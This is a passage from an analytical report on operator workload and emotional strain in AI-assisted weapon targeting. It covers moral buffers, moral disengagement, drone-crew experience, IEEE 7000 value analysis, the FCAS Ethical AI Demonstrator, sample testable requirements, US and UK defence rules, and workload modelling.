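- comparing a new image with an earlier estimate of who might be harmed;
- warning that the crew may have confused the target with another vehicle;
- recognising protected symbols, which crews can miss on infrared cameras.

All four ease the conscience by preventing the harm. They may even make the decision more stressful, since an operator who would have fired without noticing a family now has to think about them. The officer's remark therefore supports better information but not the grey squares.

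### The moral buffer

Cummings (2004) named the opposite danger in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*. A moral buffer, as she explains in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), is a kind of psychological distance, created by an interface or a process, that lets people separate themselves morally from their actions. Part of this distance comes from the screen, which makes the victims seem remote, and the rest comes from the automation. When software acts by itself and explains little, people start to treat it as an independent agent, as airline pilots do when they ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" People can then shift responsibility to the software as they might to a colleague.

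Cummings's clearest example is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to use it only for advice. But if it is right many times in a row, overworked doctors may come to treat its estimate as the decision and feel that the computer switched off the life support.

Cummings also describes a military tool for planning missile strikes that had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help function. She argues that making the work more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress. She does not show that the dog changed anyone's plan, but it is a useful example of a feature that may comfort the planner without making the plan any easier to understand.

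Her direct evidence that people blame computers is thin. It includes interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. A student who blames a computer in an interview might still feel fully responsible for a death.

### How people switch off their conscience

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people do harm without feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, applied his eight mechanisms to drones. They fall into four groups, shown here with hypothetical examples of how a weapons display might encourage each:

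| What people see differently | Bandura's mechanisms | Possible encouragement from a display |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Justifying it by a worthy goal, comparing it with something worse, giving it a harmless name | A button marked "service target" |
| Their own part in it | Shifting responsibility to others, spreading it over a group | "Recommended by system", followed by five approvals |
| The effects | Ignoring, minimising or disputing the harm | A camera that switches off before impact |
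| The victims | Denying their humanity, blaming them | A number and a risk score instead of a person |

Some real practices come close. Bandura notes that the US drone programme called its summaries of suspected terrorists "baseball cards" and successful strikes "touchdowns" or "jackpots".

Moral disengagement happens in people and organisations. A moral buffer is a feature of the equipment or procedure that makes disengagement easier. The distinction matters to engineers because they can change such features, including the labels on buttons, but cannot control an operator's conscience.

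In *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017), Bandura wrote that disengagement lets soldiers do the horrid parts of war "without being emotionally devastated". If he is right, the same disengagement that protects soldiers can also weaken their restraint, so a designer who aims only to reduce distress may reduce restraint as well.

### Cold killing

Arkin treats emotion as the main cause of atrocities. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and the political theorist Elke Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic. In Vietnam, for example, the US military measured success by counting enemy dead, which rewarded troops for killing as many suspected enemies as possible. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons revive this kind of killing and damage the moral agency of the people who use them.

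Renic and Schwarz build on three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. Authorisation means that an authority approves the violence, so people stop judging it for themselves. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can acquire such authority simply because it seems neutral and superior. Routinisation breaks the killing into small procedures, so people concentrate on doing each step well and have fewer occasions to ask whether they should kill at all. Dehumanisation reduces the targets to data, but it also affects the operators, who stop making choices based on their own values and come to closely resemble Baudissin's "functionary of violence".

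Schwarz and Renic extended the argument to AI targeting in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Opinio Juris, 2023), where they ask whether people in such systems will keep even the inclination to verify targets. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz puts it more strongly, writing that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" from the technology-saturated military. *Lethal autonomous weapons and the rise of violence without moral restraints* (2026) adds the risk of "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements when they rarely have to make any.

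The historical cases show that calm, organised killing can be monstrous, which refutes the idea that removing emotion makes war humane. They do not show that the calm caused the killing. In Vietnam, the troops had an incentive to kill, and many were frightened and angry. Renic and Schwarz say that they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide. They also concede in a footnote that dehumanisation in the US drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy and strain. This suggests that the people who choose the targets may be more detached than the people who watch them die.

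### What experiments show

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Cummings reports that 35 per cent of participants refused to continue to the end when the victim was in another room, compared with 70 per cent when they could see him. The 70 per cent figure is from a version where participants had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate. When he was in the same room but they didn't have to touch him, 60 per cent refused. Closeness therefore made a large difference, but 40 per cent of participants in the same room still gave the strongest shock.

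A newer experiment separated the effect of distance from that of the screen. As Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports, Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues asked 317 students to put ladybirds into what the students believed was a working grinder, though no ladybirds were harmed. Each student had ten ladybirds and had to put in at least two. Students who operated the machine over a video link put in more than those who sat two feet from it. Whether they believed the machine was in the same building or on the other side of the country made no significant difference. For weapons, this suggests that an operator in a tent near the front could be as detached as one on another continent, if both see the target only on a screen. But killing a person is so different from killing an insect that we can infer little about drone crews from the size of the effect.

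How a display shows people also matters. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction partners*, found that people behaved more selfishly towards others whose images a filter had blurred. Selfishness is far from violence, but the finding is a reason to be wary of displays that hide faces to make killing emotionally easier.

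In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw an automated system and could choose from one, two, four or six actions. Those with only one action felt less morally responsible, but having two, four or six made no significant difference. An operator who can realistically only approve is in a similar position to the people with one action. Adding a reject button may therefore help operators feel responsible, provided they can realistically use it, but a long menu of actions seems unnecessary.

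But making people aware of the consequences does not ensure they think for themselves. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone mission had to decide whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. An artificial agent then commented on each decision. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, even though its comments were random. A display that keeps the moral stakes in view may therefore not prevent automation bias. Authority may add to the problem, since *Robots in the moral loop* cites research in which people obeyed robot authority figures about as much as human ones.

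Showing operators the people near a target may not be enough either. In five studies, Danielson (2024) found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, and are therefore less concerned about harming them. An operator may therefore read the label "unknown" on a display as "hostile".

### What the drone crews add

Drone crews suffer the distress described in the previous section and sometimes refuse to fire, so distance does not numb people completely. Cummings cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from far away, but British Reaper crews have regularly refused when civilians might have died. For *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) interviewed 72 members of the British Reaper community and watched strikes in real time. Some crews who held their fire then had to watch friendly soldiers under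 attack without being able to help. Lee concluded that the video drew crews further into events, mentally and emotionally.

Bandura had already noted that close-up video of dead women and children haunted drone operators. This fits his theory, because he argued that people can ignore harm that is out of sight, and the camera puts it back in sight. He also thought that having to switch one's morality off for work and on again at home was itself a strain. If so, a moral buffer may not even protect operators for long.

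But the theory fits almost any outcome, since calm crews can be described as disengaged and distressed crews as having failed to disengage. One sensor operator told Lee that Islamic State was "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of its crimes. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura saw dehumanisation. We cannot tell from the remark alone who is right, and a designer who found a crew untroubled by its strikes would face the same uncertainty. Devitt points out that most remote pilots develop neither PTSD nor moral injury, and many may simply believe their strikes were justified.

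Distress over killing does not prove that crews show restraint either. The British crews worked under a policy of zero civilian casualties, so it is unclear how often they held back out of compassion and how often because of the policy. People can also suffer greatly over a strike and still carry out the next one. The crews' experience shows that remote killing need not feel like a video game, but not that strong feelings lead to better decisions.

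### Avoidable strain and moral awareness

Designers can take a middle position between numbing operators and leaving them to suffer. They can remove strain unrelated to the moral weight of the decision, such as confusion, needless haste and noise, while leaving operators fully aware that they may be about to kill someone. Koch comes close to this position in wanting automation to take over routine and mass tasks so that people can concentrate on perceiving the situation and acting responsibly.

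The crew of the USS Vincennes, for example, worked under avoidable strain. According to Cummings, the ship's display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a fight the crew had to compare altitudes from different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have removed that work without hiding anything about the people on board the aircraft. It would also have given the crew a reason to doubt that they were under attack.

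This suggests testing any feature meant to reduce stress by asking whether it also removes a fact or feeling that might lead a reasonable person to refuse. The arrow passes this test, as does a system that stops repeating an alarm the crew has already acknowledged, but the grey squares fail it. Haste is harder to judge, because software can remove delays but can't slow an incoming missile.

Reassurance is also a difficult case. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues that service members can fight in good conscience if they trust that their leaders have considered the ethics of designing and using autonomous weapons. That seems fair, since no operator can examine an entire weapons system before each shift. But trusting that someone else has dealt with the ethics is also what Kelman meant by authorisation. Their leaders' assurance gives operators good reason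 to believe that the system works as intended, but they should still ask whether each strike is right.

### Showing or hiding the aftermath

Suppose an operator has destroyed one of the twelve highlighted vehicles and the drone can stay overhead for ten more minutes. The designers have to decide whether the operator sees what happens next.

The best reason to show operators the aftermath of a strike is that people need to learn from their mistakes. An overloaded operator will let some of the software's wrong proposals through. If the camera switches off each time and nobody reports back, the software will look perfect to the operator, who will then trust it more and have no way of finding out that this is a mistake.

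However, crews cannot tell from much of what the camera shows whether the strike was right. A pilot told Lee how crews stay to watch others bring the body to the man's wife and children, and how someone may "sob so hard their body is convulsing". A family would grieve like this whether or not the man was a lawful target. But the scene does show what killing someone does, and Schwarz and Cummings want to preserve awareness of that. Here the same pictures cause both the strain and the moral awareness, so a designer cannot remove the strain without losing some of the awareness.

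Hiding the pictures might not spare the operator from guilt. Renic and Schwarz describe Claude Eatherly, a US pilot who had a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and felt immense guilt about it for years. A later biographer disputed parts of his story, but people can clearly feel guilty about deaths they never saw.

The experiments do not settle the matter, because they varied what people saw before or while they did harm, not afterwards. Operators who know they will have to watch the aftermath might hesitate more. Hesitation could spare a family beside the vehicle, but it could also delay help for soldiers nearby.

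A reasonable compromise is to show operators everything that could still be a reason to stop the strike, and afterwards have another trained person review the footage and tell them what it showed, including any unintended deaths. This spares operators the most graphic scenes without keeping them ignorant. But someone else then has to watch those scenes, and the operator learns of a death as a line in a report, which is the kind of abstraction Schwarz criticises. The compromise also leaves out the commander, who decides how many targets a crew handles in a shift and may see the results only as a count. If the footage is meant to restrain anyone, showing it to the commander may do more good than showing it to the operator.

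## Turning the demand into requirements that can be tested

In a contract for a targeting system, the requirement "The operator shall not be overloaded" would be too vague to verify. Suppose the manufacturer tests the system by giving a former test pilot ten minutes to handle five vehicles, and the air force then gives a lieutenant at the end of a night shift two minutes to handle twelve. The manufacturer could truthfully report that the operator coped, and the lieutenant could truthfully report being overloaded, because the requirement doesn't specify the type of operator, the task, the conditions or how to measure overload.

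The manufacturer could also meet the line with a bad design that makes approval effortless, since people who approve every recommendation without looking are never overloaded. To prevent this, a requirement has to limit people's load and also set a standard for their work. Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering*, part of a set of guidelines for space programmes, combines the two. It covers adequate time for operators to review and decide, as well as the measurement of workload, error rates and situation awareness (how well people understand what is happening around them).

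Koch's demand is much broader than a contract requirement. Before anyone can set numerical requirements, someone has to find out which human concerns a particular system affects. The IEEE 7000 standard is meant to organise that search.

### IEEE 7000 and the uncrewed tank

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional body, published the standard in September 2021. It prescribes a process and the results the process must produce, but sets no limits for workload or anything else. Hofstetter and Verbovszky explain it with an imaginary weapon, a version of the German Gepard anti-aircraft tank in which AI replaces the three-person crew.

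The team begins by deciding what it is examining and where people will use it. If the tank relies on its own sensors, the team has to include them. If it receives data from a network, the team also has to ask who supplies the data and how openly they handle it. A tank that only demonstrates the technology mainly concerns auditors, parliament and the procurement agency, but a tank that fights in Ukraine also concerns soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.

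All these people are stakeholders. A "value lead", a specialist who knows both ethics and the technical field, collects their concerns and has to keep personal opinions out of the work. The value lead asks them to look at the tank from the viewpoint of three ethical theories:

- Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so the stakeholders consider what good and harm the tank would do. For example, it would protect its former crew, because nobody would sit inside it.
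- In duty ethics, some acts are right or wrong whatever the result, so the stakeholders consider which rules must always hold.
- In virtue ethics, character is what counts, so the stakeholders consider how the tank might change the people who use it. It might make them careless or make killing seem trivial.

Hofstetter and Verbovszky also place physical and psychological harm to operators under virtue ethics. The process can therefore cover emotional load, but only if somebody raises it. If only engineers and procurement officials meet, it might never come up.

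The value lead then sorts the answers into core values, which are desirable for their own sake, and value qualities, which are more concrete aspects of a core value. For example, if a stakeholder insists that the tank must not fire without a person's approval, the value lead records "authorisation of fire" as a quality of the core value human dignity. Tables link each statement to a value, so engineers can later trace a function of the tank back to the person who asked for it.

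After the stakeholders approve the tables, the team ranks the values, also taking into account the law and the manufacturer's mission and economic interests. Those economic interests can push concerns about workload down the ranking, because a second operator or a longer look at each target costs money. A buyer should therefore find out who ranked the values and which ranked lowest.

"Authorisation of fire" is still too abstract to build, so the team turns it into ethical value requirements, which can be technical, organisational or social. The tank could display the probability that a target is legitimate, say 98.9 per cent, and a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful. The operator could then press a button to hand the engagement over to the AI. Testers can compare the countdown with the time that was actually left.

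Finally, the team looks for anything that could make a requirement fail and adds controls. A countdown might be accurate on the developers' data but wrong in an unfamiliar landscape, so the team could require them to test it on new data or publish their test data. The value lead ranks ordinary risks like this by likelihood. A wrong figure of 98.9 per cent is more serious because it threatens human dignity. The team doesn't weigh such a danger against other risks, and the developers have to take precautions as early as possible.

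The test only shows whether the countdown is accurate, so Hofstetter and Verbovszky claim too much when they conclude that this makes the ethics of an AI measurable. If the countdown correctly shows three seconds, the tank passes even though the operator has no time to judge. A ticking display may even add to the pressure. To protect authorisation, the team would also have to require a minimum time, such as 20 seconds, to remain when the software requests approval, and check that operators reject wrong targets in that time. Even an accurate 98.9 per cent means that about 11 of every 1,000 such targets are not legitimate, and the operator can't tell from the figure which ones.

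The values in the example came from the interviews with ten officers described earlier. Those interviews are enough to illustrate a method, but the stakeholders of a tank used in war would include civilians living near its targets, and no such civilians were interviewed.

People disagree about whether the standard suits weapons. Hofstetter and Verbovszky think it applies fully to defence, although they report that the standards body's vote on this was very close. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) records that the FCAS working group heard reasons in March 2023 why the standard might not fully fit their programme, but doesn't list them. One plausible difficulty is that the stakeholders most affected by a weapon are the people it is meant to kill, who can't take part in a workshop. Someone else, perhaps a military lawyer, would have to represent their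 interests.

Certification under the standard also covers only a single system, not a whole company. This makes sense for workload, since a display that suits one mission may overwhelm the operator in another, but it means a manufacturer can't reuse one analysis for every product.

Azzano, Boria and colleagues, a group of Airbus engineers, tried a checklist instead. In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, they applied a European Commission expert group's questions on trustworthy AI to target recognition and found about 90 per cent of those on transparency and accountability fully applicable. They left the questions on human agency and oversight for later, although these are the most likely to concern the operator's load. Hofstetter and Verbovszky object to such checklists because the lists fix in advance which qualities matter. A checklist is still quicker than a full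 value analysis and may catch obvious omissions, but it doesn't supply limits. Azzano and colleagues acknowledge that someone will still have to write clear requirements.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

To set limits, engineers need a situation in which they can measure what people manage to do. The FCAS working group built one, the Ethical AI Demonstrator. In FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), slides from a meeting in Berlin, the mission with the highlighted vehicles is part of an attack on an enemy power relay station near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. The operator has to find SA-22s, Russian-designed air defence vehicles with missiles and guns, and review as many AI-marked vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the uncrewed aircraft and shoots it down.

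The designers made the search realistically difficult. The enemy may have covered the weapons with tarpaulins, and many civilian and friendly lorries look similar. Some SA-22s, such as those of the United Arab Emirates, are mounted on German-made lorries. Two batteries already guard the station, and two more arrive while military convoys pass through the area and distract the operator.

On a sample screen, the software marks four vehicles with certainties between 62 and 83 per cent. On the military reporting scale that Koch cites, all four are only "likely". The detail panel for the 83 per cent vehicle highlights a radar and a cannon, and has space for signals intelligence (information from intercepted radio and radar signals). The operator can then confirm the vehicle, reject it or investigate further.

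An SA-22 takes about five minutes to set up, but can then launch a missile four to six seconds after acquiring a target. The operator may therefore have several minutes to decide, or almost no time if the vehicles have already set up. If the operator rejects a real SA-22, it may shoot down the crewed jets that follow, and if the operator mistakenly confirms an ordinary lorry, its driver may die.

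Koch and Keisinger (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, want to compare how people do the task with and without AI. They admit that the detailed panels are of limited use when there are too many objects or too little time, and expect to learn from the demonstrator which situations are critical. Engineers could use that finding to estimate how many vehicles a person can properly check in a given time.

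The panels explain the software's classifications because a bare percentage gives an operator little to check. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined submarine display in which the software can't classify a fishing boat as military or civilian. A coloured overlay shows that the harpoon on the boat pushed the classification towards "military", so the operator can discount the harpoon. But looking at the overlay takes time, and a test should include that time in the workload.

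Publications about the demonstrator mostly describe its design and purpose. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Oßwald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) presents it as a contribution to the debate about military AI, and the paper's summary includes no results from operators. In July 2024, Koch reported that the project had so far examined only observing and orienting. It had not yet examined deciding and acting, the steps in which a person releases or withholds a strike and emotional strain is likely to be greatest. No figures seem to have been published on how many vehicles people reviewed in time, how many errors they caught or how stressed they were.

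That makes the demonstrator useful for writing requirements but not yet for setting their limits. Its designers built it to let politicians, officers and engineers experience an ethical problem they had only discussed in the abstract, which it can do well without measuring anyone. At the March 2023 meeting, participants used it to debate whether an AI has to understand a legal rule or only produce results that comply with it.

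### A cognitive requirement

A requirement for the demonstrator's scenario could look like this, with two minutes as the assumed time before the aircraft is lost and all other limits chosen for illustration:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | For every vehicle the software marks, the crew examines the enlarged image, compares it with another source, and confirms, rejects or holds the vehicle for investigation. |
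| Conditions | The software marks twelve vehicles among civilian lorries and a passing convoy. In some runs it misclassifies one or two of them. The crews come from units that will use the system. |
| Time | The crew has two minutes from the first marking. Any vehicle it has not checked by then stays unconfirmed. |
| Success rate | In at least nine runs out of ten, the crew checks all twelve vehicles. Over all runs, crews stop at least four in five wrong classifications and confirm at least nine in ten correct ones. |
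| Workload limit | Nobody is busy for more than 70 per cent of the two minutes. |
| Test method | At least 29 crews do one scored run each in a simulator, where the testers know what every vehicle really is. |

Several of these lines close loopholes. Crews could pass a requirement that covered only speed by confirming everything, or one that covered only wrong classifications by rejecting everything, and in the second case the jets would fly into missiles. The rule that unchecked vehicles stay unconfirmed prevents the software's classification from being accepted just because time ran out.

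The 70 per cent limit is the rule of thumb for utilisation described earlier. Testers could replace it with a limit based on a questionnaire or sensor readings. A design in which one operator needs 30 seconds per vehicle would fail by a wide margin, so the requirement would expose the bad design.

To be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is at least 90 per cent, the testers need 29 runs without a failure, because crews who succeed exactly 90 per cent of the time would manage this with a probability of only 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent. To allow one failure, they need 46 runs. Nine successes in ten runs would be much weaker evidence, since crews who succeed only 80 per cent of the time would do at least that well in 38 per cent of such tests. Repeating the test many times with the same few crews wouldn't be a proper substitute for testing many crews, because it would mostly show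 how good those few are.

The planted errors are harder to design. If the software makes a mistake in every run, crews soon expect one and check more carefully than they would on duty. If it makes mistakes as rarely as a good system does, the testers may need hundreds of runs to learn whether crews notice them. A reasonable compromise is to include many runs without errors, tell crews only that the software is imperfect, and treat the result as an optimistic estimate of how well they would catch errors on duty.

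Engineers can measure whether crews stop four in five wrong classifications. Even at that rate, one wrong target could still get through for every 100 markings, as calculated earlier. Military and political leaders, not engineers, have to decide whether to accept that, and if the figure is written down, they at least have to see what they are accepting.

### An emotional requirement

An equally specific requirement for emotional load could read:

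"The proportion of operators who develop symptoms of PTSD or moral injury during their first twelve months of authorising strikes with the system shall be no more than X percentage points higher than in comparable crews who do not authorise strikes. Psychologists outside the chain of command shall assess both groups in confidence before the first mission and after one, six and twelve months."

It names the task, the period, the comparison and the method. But it is very difficult to choose X.

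A target of zero harm would reward the kind of display discussed earlier that numbs operators to what they are doing, although zero would be a reasonable aim in most safety work. A higher figure is no easier to defend, because the ministry would have to state publicly how many of its soldiers it is prepared to harm. It does something similar when it accepts a certain risk of crashes, but it can count crashes and knows what causes most of them.

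The choice of measure also changes the result. The rate of PTSD symptoms among American drone crews was 1.6 per cent under one set of criteria and 4.3 per cent under another. Moral injury has no agreed definition. A manufacturer and a ministry could therefore argue for years about whether a system had met the requirement, as they could about the word "overloaded".

Even with an agreed measure, a test might need more people than any trial has. Suppose 4 per cent of crew members would develop symptoms anyway and the system doubled this to 8 per cent. Researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total, about 1,100, is close to the number who answered the US Air Force's survey of drone crews in 2012. A small force would never have enough operators, and in a large one the groups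 would probably also differ in their shifts and in what they had seen.

A simulator can test the cognitive requirement before anyone buys the system, because reviewing twelve simulated vehicles is much like reviewing twelve real ones. But it can't show how an operator will feel six months after a death, because no one dies in a simulation. Results for the emotional requirement would arrive only after the force had been using the system for a year.

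Some conditions that probably affect the strain can be tested early. For example, a contract could require that operators be able to withdraw an approval with one action, without giving a reason, at any time until the weapon is released, and that inaction never count as approval. Testers could have a person walk into the picture just after the approval and count how often operators stop the strike in time. This fits Koch's view that even when combat decisions have to be automatic, the operator must still be able to say "nevertheless" and overrule the system.

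Operators could still suffer using a system that passes this test, because being able to refuse doesn't make every approved strike easy to live with. For now, the best arrangement is probably to make such conditions binding before purchase, monitor the operators' health afterwards, and agree on who has to act if it gets worse. X would then be the threshold for reviewing the system and how the force uses it, and the ministry could set it more cautiously than a limit for rejecting a finished product.

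### What American rules require

The Pentagon has long had rules for fitting equipment to people. Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, requires defence programmes to practise human systems integration. The *Human Systems Integration* web page of the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, still relies on this instruction. The page defines the work as covering human factors engineering, crew numbers, personnel, training, safety and occupational health, protection and survivability, and living conditions. The page also quotes Directive 5000.01, which requires planning for all this to begin early in a programme.

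These rules bind the Pentagon's own organisations, and a manufacturer has to follow them only to the extent that its contract requires. The rules' stated goal is the best performance from the whole system at the lowest total cost. This gives programme managers good reason to care about an operator who misses targets, but less reason to care about one who performs perfectly for two years and then can't sleep, unless someone counts the cost of treating or replacing that person.

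Manufacturers more often encounter *MIL-STD-46855A*, a military standard that buyers cite in contracts. It sets out the human engineering work a contractor has to do, including an analysis of tasks and workload. The buyer may adopt only parts of it, so a rushed programme can leave out the workload analysis. Contractors also have to achieve the "required effectiveness of human performance", which someone must first specify. Without a requirement like the one for the twelve vehicles, a contractor could do the analysis carefully and have nothing to compare the results with.

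Document Center's catalogue entry, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011), lists the 2011 version of the standard as current and records that the Pentagon confirmed it in 2016 and 2020. The standard now has to cover AI, and its method still applies despite its age, because a contractor can analyse the task of checking an AI's recommendation like any other. Programme staff who need help with the wording can also use the US Air Force's *HSI Requirements Guide*, which contains sample requirements from approved programmes and advice on commonly misunderstood terms.

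The process around these rules has changed a great deal since late 2025. A new process for setting joint military requirements replaced the old one, JCIDS, on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. The Pentagon also amended its main instruction on running acquisition programmes, 5000.02, in April. The changes affect who can insist on human systems integration, though they don't abolish it. The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 gives programme leaders the authority to "quickly adjust system features to deliver on time and under budget".

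That authority could help operators if a leader uses it to fix a confusing display within weeks. It could also hurt them if a leader uses it to remove the second seat at the control station to save time and money. A precise requirement offers some protection, because the leader can easily claim that the remaining operator is "not overloaded", but not that this person passed a test with twelve vehicles if the crews failed it.

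### Directive 3000.09 and human judgement

For weapons with autonomous functions, the most important American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers can check much of the interface, but they can't check whether the level of human judgement is "appropriate" without further detail, because the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of errors that people must catch.

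The vagueness has a purpose, since the right amount of judgement differs between a missile defence system with seconds to react and a drone searching for a parked vehicle. But someone has to define that amount for each weapon, and outsiders can't see whether anyone does. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review.

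The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and the deadline passed on 3 September. No new text seems to be public, so the January 2023 version remains the one to work from. An annual review could be a good opportunity to add measurable limits, but it could equally weaken the existing rules, since the same memorandum orders the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several earlier oversight requirements.

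Congress may turn part of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the department to ensure appropriate levels of human judgement, and would require systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A law would be more binding than a directive, which the Pentagon can change by itself. But the bill would repeat the directive's undefined word "appropriate", so an operator with eight seconds per target would be no better protected unless someone also decided that eight seconds are too few.

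### British rules and the missing emotional limit

Britain divides its rules in a similar way. JSP 936, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, is the ministry's main internal rulebook for dependable AI. Its first part is a directive that people in defence must follow. Defence Standard 00-251, from 2016, covers human factors integration, the British counterpart of human systems integration. Like the American military standard, it binds a manufacturer when a contract cites it. Since the ministry can revise or withdraw its standards, the contract should name the exact issue.

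None of these American and British rules sets a limit for emotional load. The Department of War's page lists "sensory, cognitive, and physical workload" as a subject for research, but not emotional load. Occupational health could include psychological harm, and the Pentagon has traditionally considered morale when it sets standards for living conditions, but a programme can meet the requirements in both areas without anyone considering what it is like to authorise a strike. Directive 3000.09 concerns the judgement people exercise and doesn't address how exercising it affects them.

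JSP 936 comes closest, because its principle of human-centricity requires teams to consider the full range of an AI system's effects on people throughout the system's life. An operator's guilt a year after a strike is one such effect. But the principle sets no measure or limit, so a team could comply by discussing that guilt once and recording the discussion. A ministry that wants more would have to write its own requirement into the contract and pay for years of follow-up.

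## Predicting workload before a system is built

Testing 29 crews on the twelve vehicles requires a simulator, a working display and available crews. By the time a programme has these, it has usually decided how many people will sit at the control station and which tasks the software will do, and changing either decision is expensive. Engineers therefore try to predict workload earlier, from a description of the mission.

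Designers break the mission into tasks, estimate how long each one takes and how much it demands of a person, then lay the tasks on a timeline and look for conflicts. Suppose an operator starts checking a vehicle at second 0 and needs 25 seconds, a radio message arrives at second 10 and lasts 8 seconds, and a written fuel warning appears at second 20. The operator has to judge the vehicle while listening to the message from second 10 to second 18, and has to look at both the vehicle and the warning from second 20. The designer can delay the fuel warning by ten seconds, which takes almost no effort before the system is built.

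### Ten objects in three minutes

Suppose software marks ten objects, the operator needs 25 seconds to check each one properly, and the aircraft can stay for 180 seconds. The work takes 10 × 25 = 250 seconds, or 139 per cent of the available time, so one operator cannot properly check all ten. Seven objects take 175 seconds, which leaves only 5 seconds to spare. Under the 70 per cent ceiling described earlier, the operator may be busy for only 126 seconds, which is enough for five objects.

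The calculation treats every check as equally long, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that each object is equally likely to be easy and take 15 seconds or to be hard and take 35. The average is still 25 seconds, but the operator can no longer count on finishing seven:

| Objects to check | Average work | Chance of finishing in 180 seconds | Chance if a radio message also takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
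| 5 | 125 seconds | 100% | 97% |
| 6 | 150 seconds | 89% | 66% |
| 7 | 175 seconds | 50% | 23% |
| 8 | 200 seconds | 36% | 14% |
| 10 | 250 seconds | 1% | 0.1% |

With seven objects, the work fits the available time on average, but the operator runs out of time in half of the missions. Even six objects are slightly too many if nine in ten missions must succeed.

Real missions have too many interacting tasks for exact calculations like these. A simulation draws a random duration for each task, plays the mission through and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts can then see how often the crew finished, when queues built up and which tasks were late. They can also make one event depend on another. For example, an operator who falls behind might get a radio call asking why.

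The results in the table still depend on the analysts' assumption that every mission has a random mix of easy and hard objects. If fog makes all the objects hard on half of the days and clear weather makes them all easy on the other half, the average check still takes 25 seconds. But the operator finishes six objects on only 50 per cent of days instead of 89 per cent, because foggy days have no easy objects to make up for the hard ones. An analyst who draws each duration independently of the others would miss this drop.

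### Finding out what experts notice

Analysts have to estimate the 25 seconds because nobody can time people using a system that doesn't exist yet. They can ask people who do similar work, but a quick description, like a manual, often leaves out the hardest part. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice, how they interpret it and what they decide.

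In a typical interview, the interviewer asks an expert to describe one difficult mission, draws up a timeline, and then goes back to each turning point to ask what the expert saw, what they expected to happen next and what a beginner would have missed. An image analyst might answer that she hardly looked at the lorry because she was searching for the deep tracks that a heavy launcher leaves in a field. The manual may mention only inspecting the vehicle, so her answer adds a task to the timeline. It also gives the designers a reason not to crop the picture tightly around the vehicle.

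*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) explains why such interviews matter for future US Army helicopters. Early decision researchers mostly had college students choose between options in a laboratory, but experts under time pressure often don't compare options. They recognise a situation as similar to one they remember, consider whether the earlier solution would work again and, if so, use it. A timeline that gives a pilot twenty seconds to compare three options may therefore allot that time to the wrong task, because the pilot may need it to understand what is going on.

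Interviews are less reliable for new kinds of work, since experts know today's aircraft and not one that will direct a group of small drones. The US Army tried to deal with this in a programme on crews for its future helicopters, which produced a method called Integrated Cognitive Analyses for Human-Machine Teaming. Ernst, Militello and Roth describe its six activities in the *Journal of Aircraft*:

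1. Represent the future world in which the crew will work, including its missions and equipment.
2. Identify what the crew will have to notice, understand and decide.
3. Identify what that world will demand of people.
4. Explore how the people and the automation depend on each other.
5. Model and simulate the designs.
6. Compare the designs and what each one gains and gives up.

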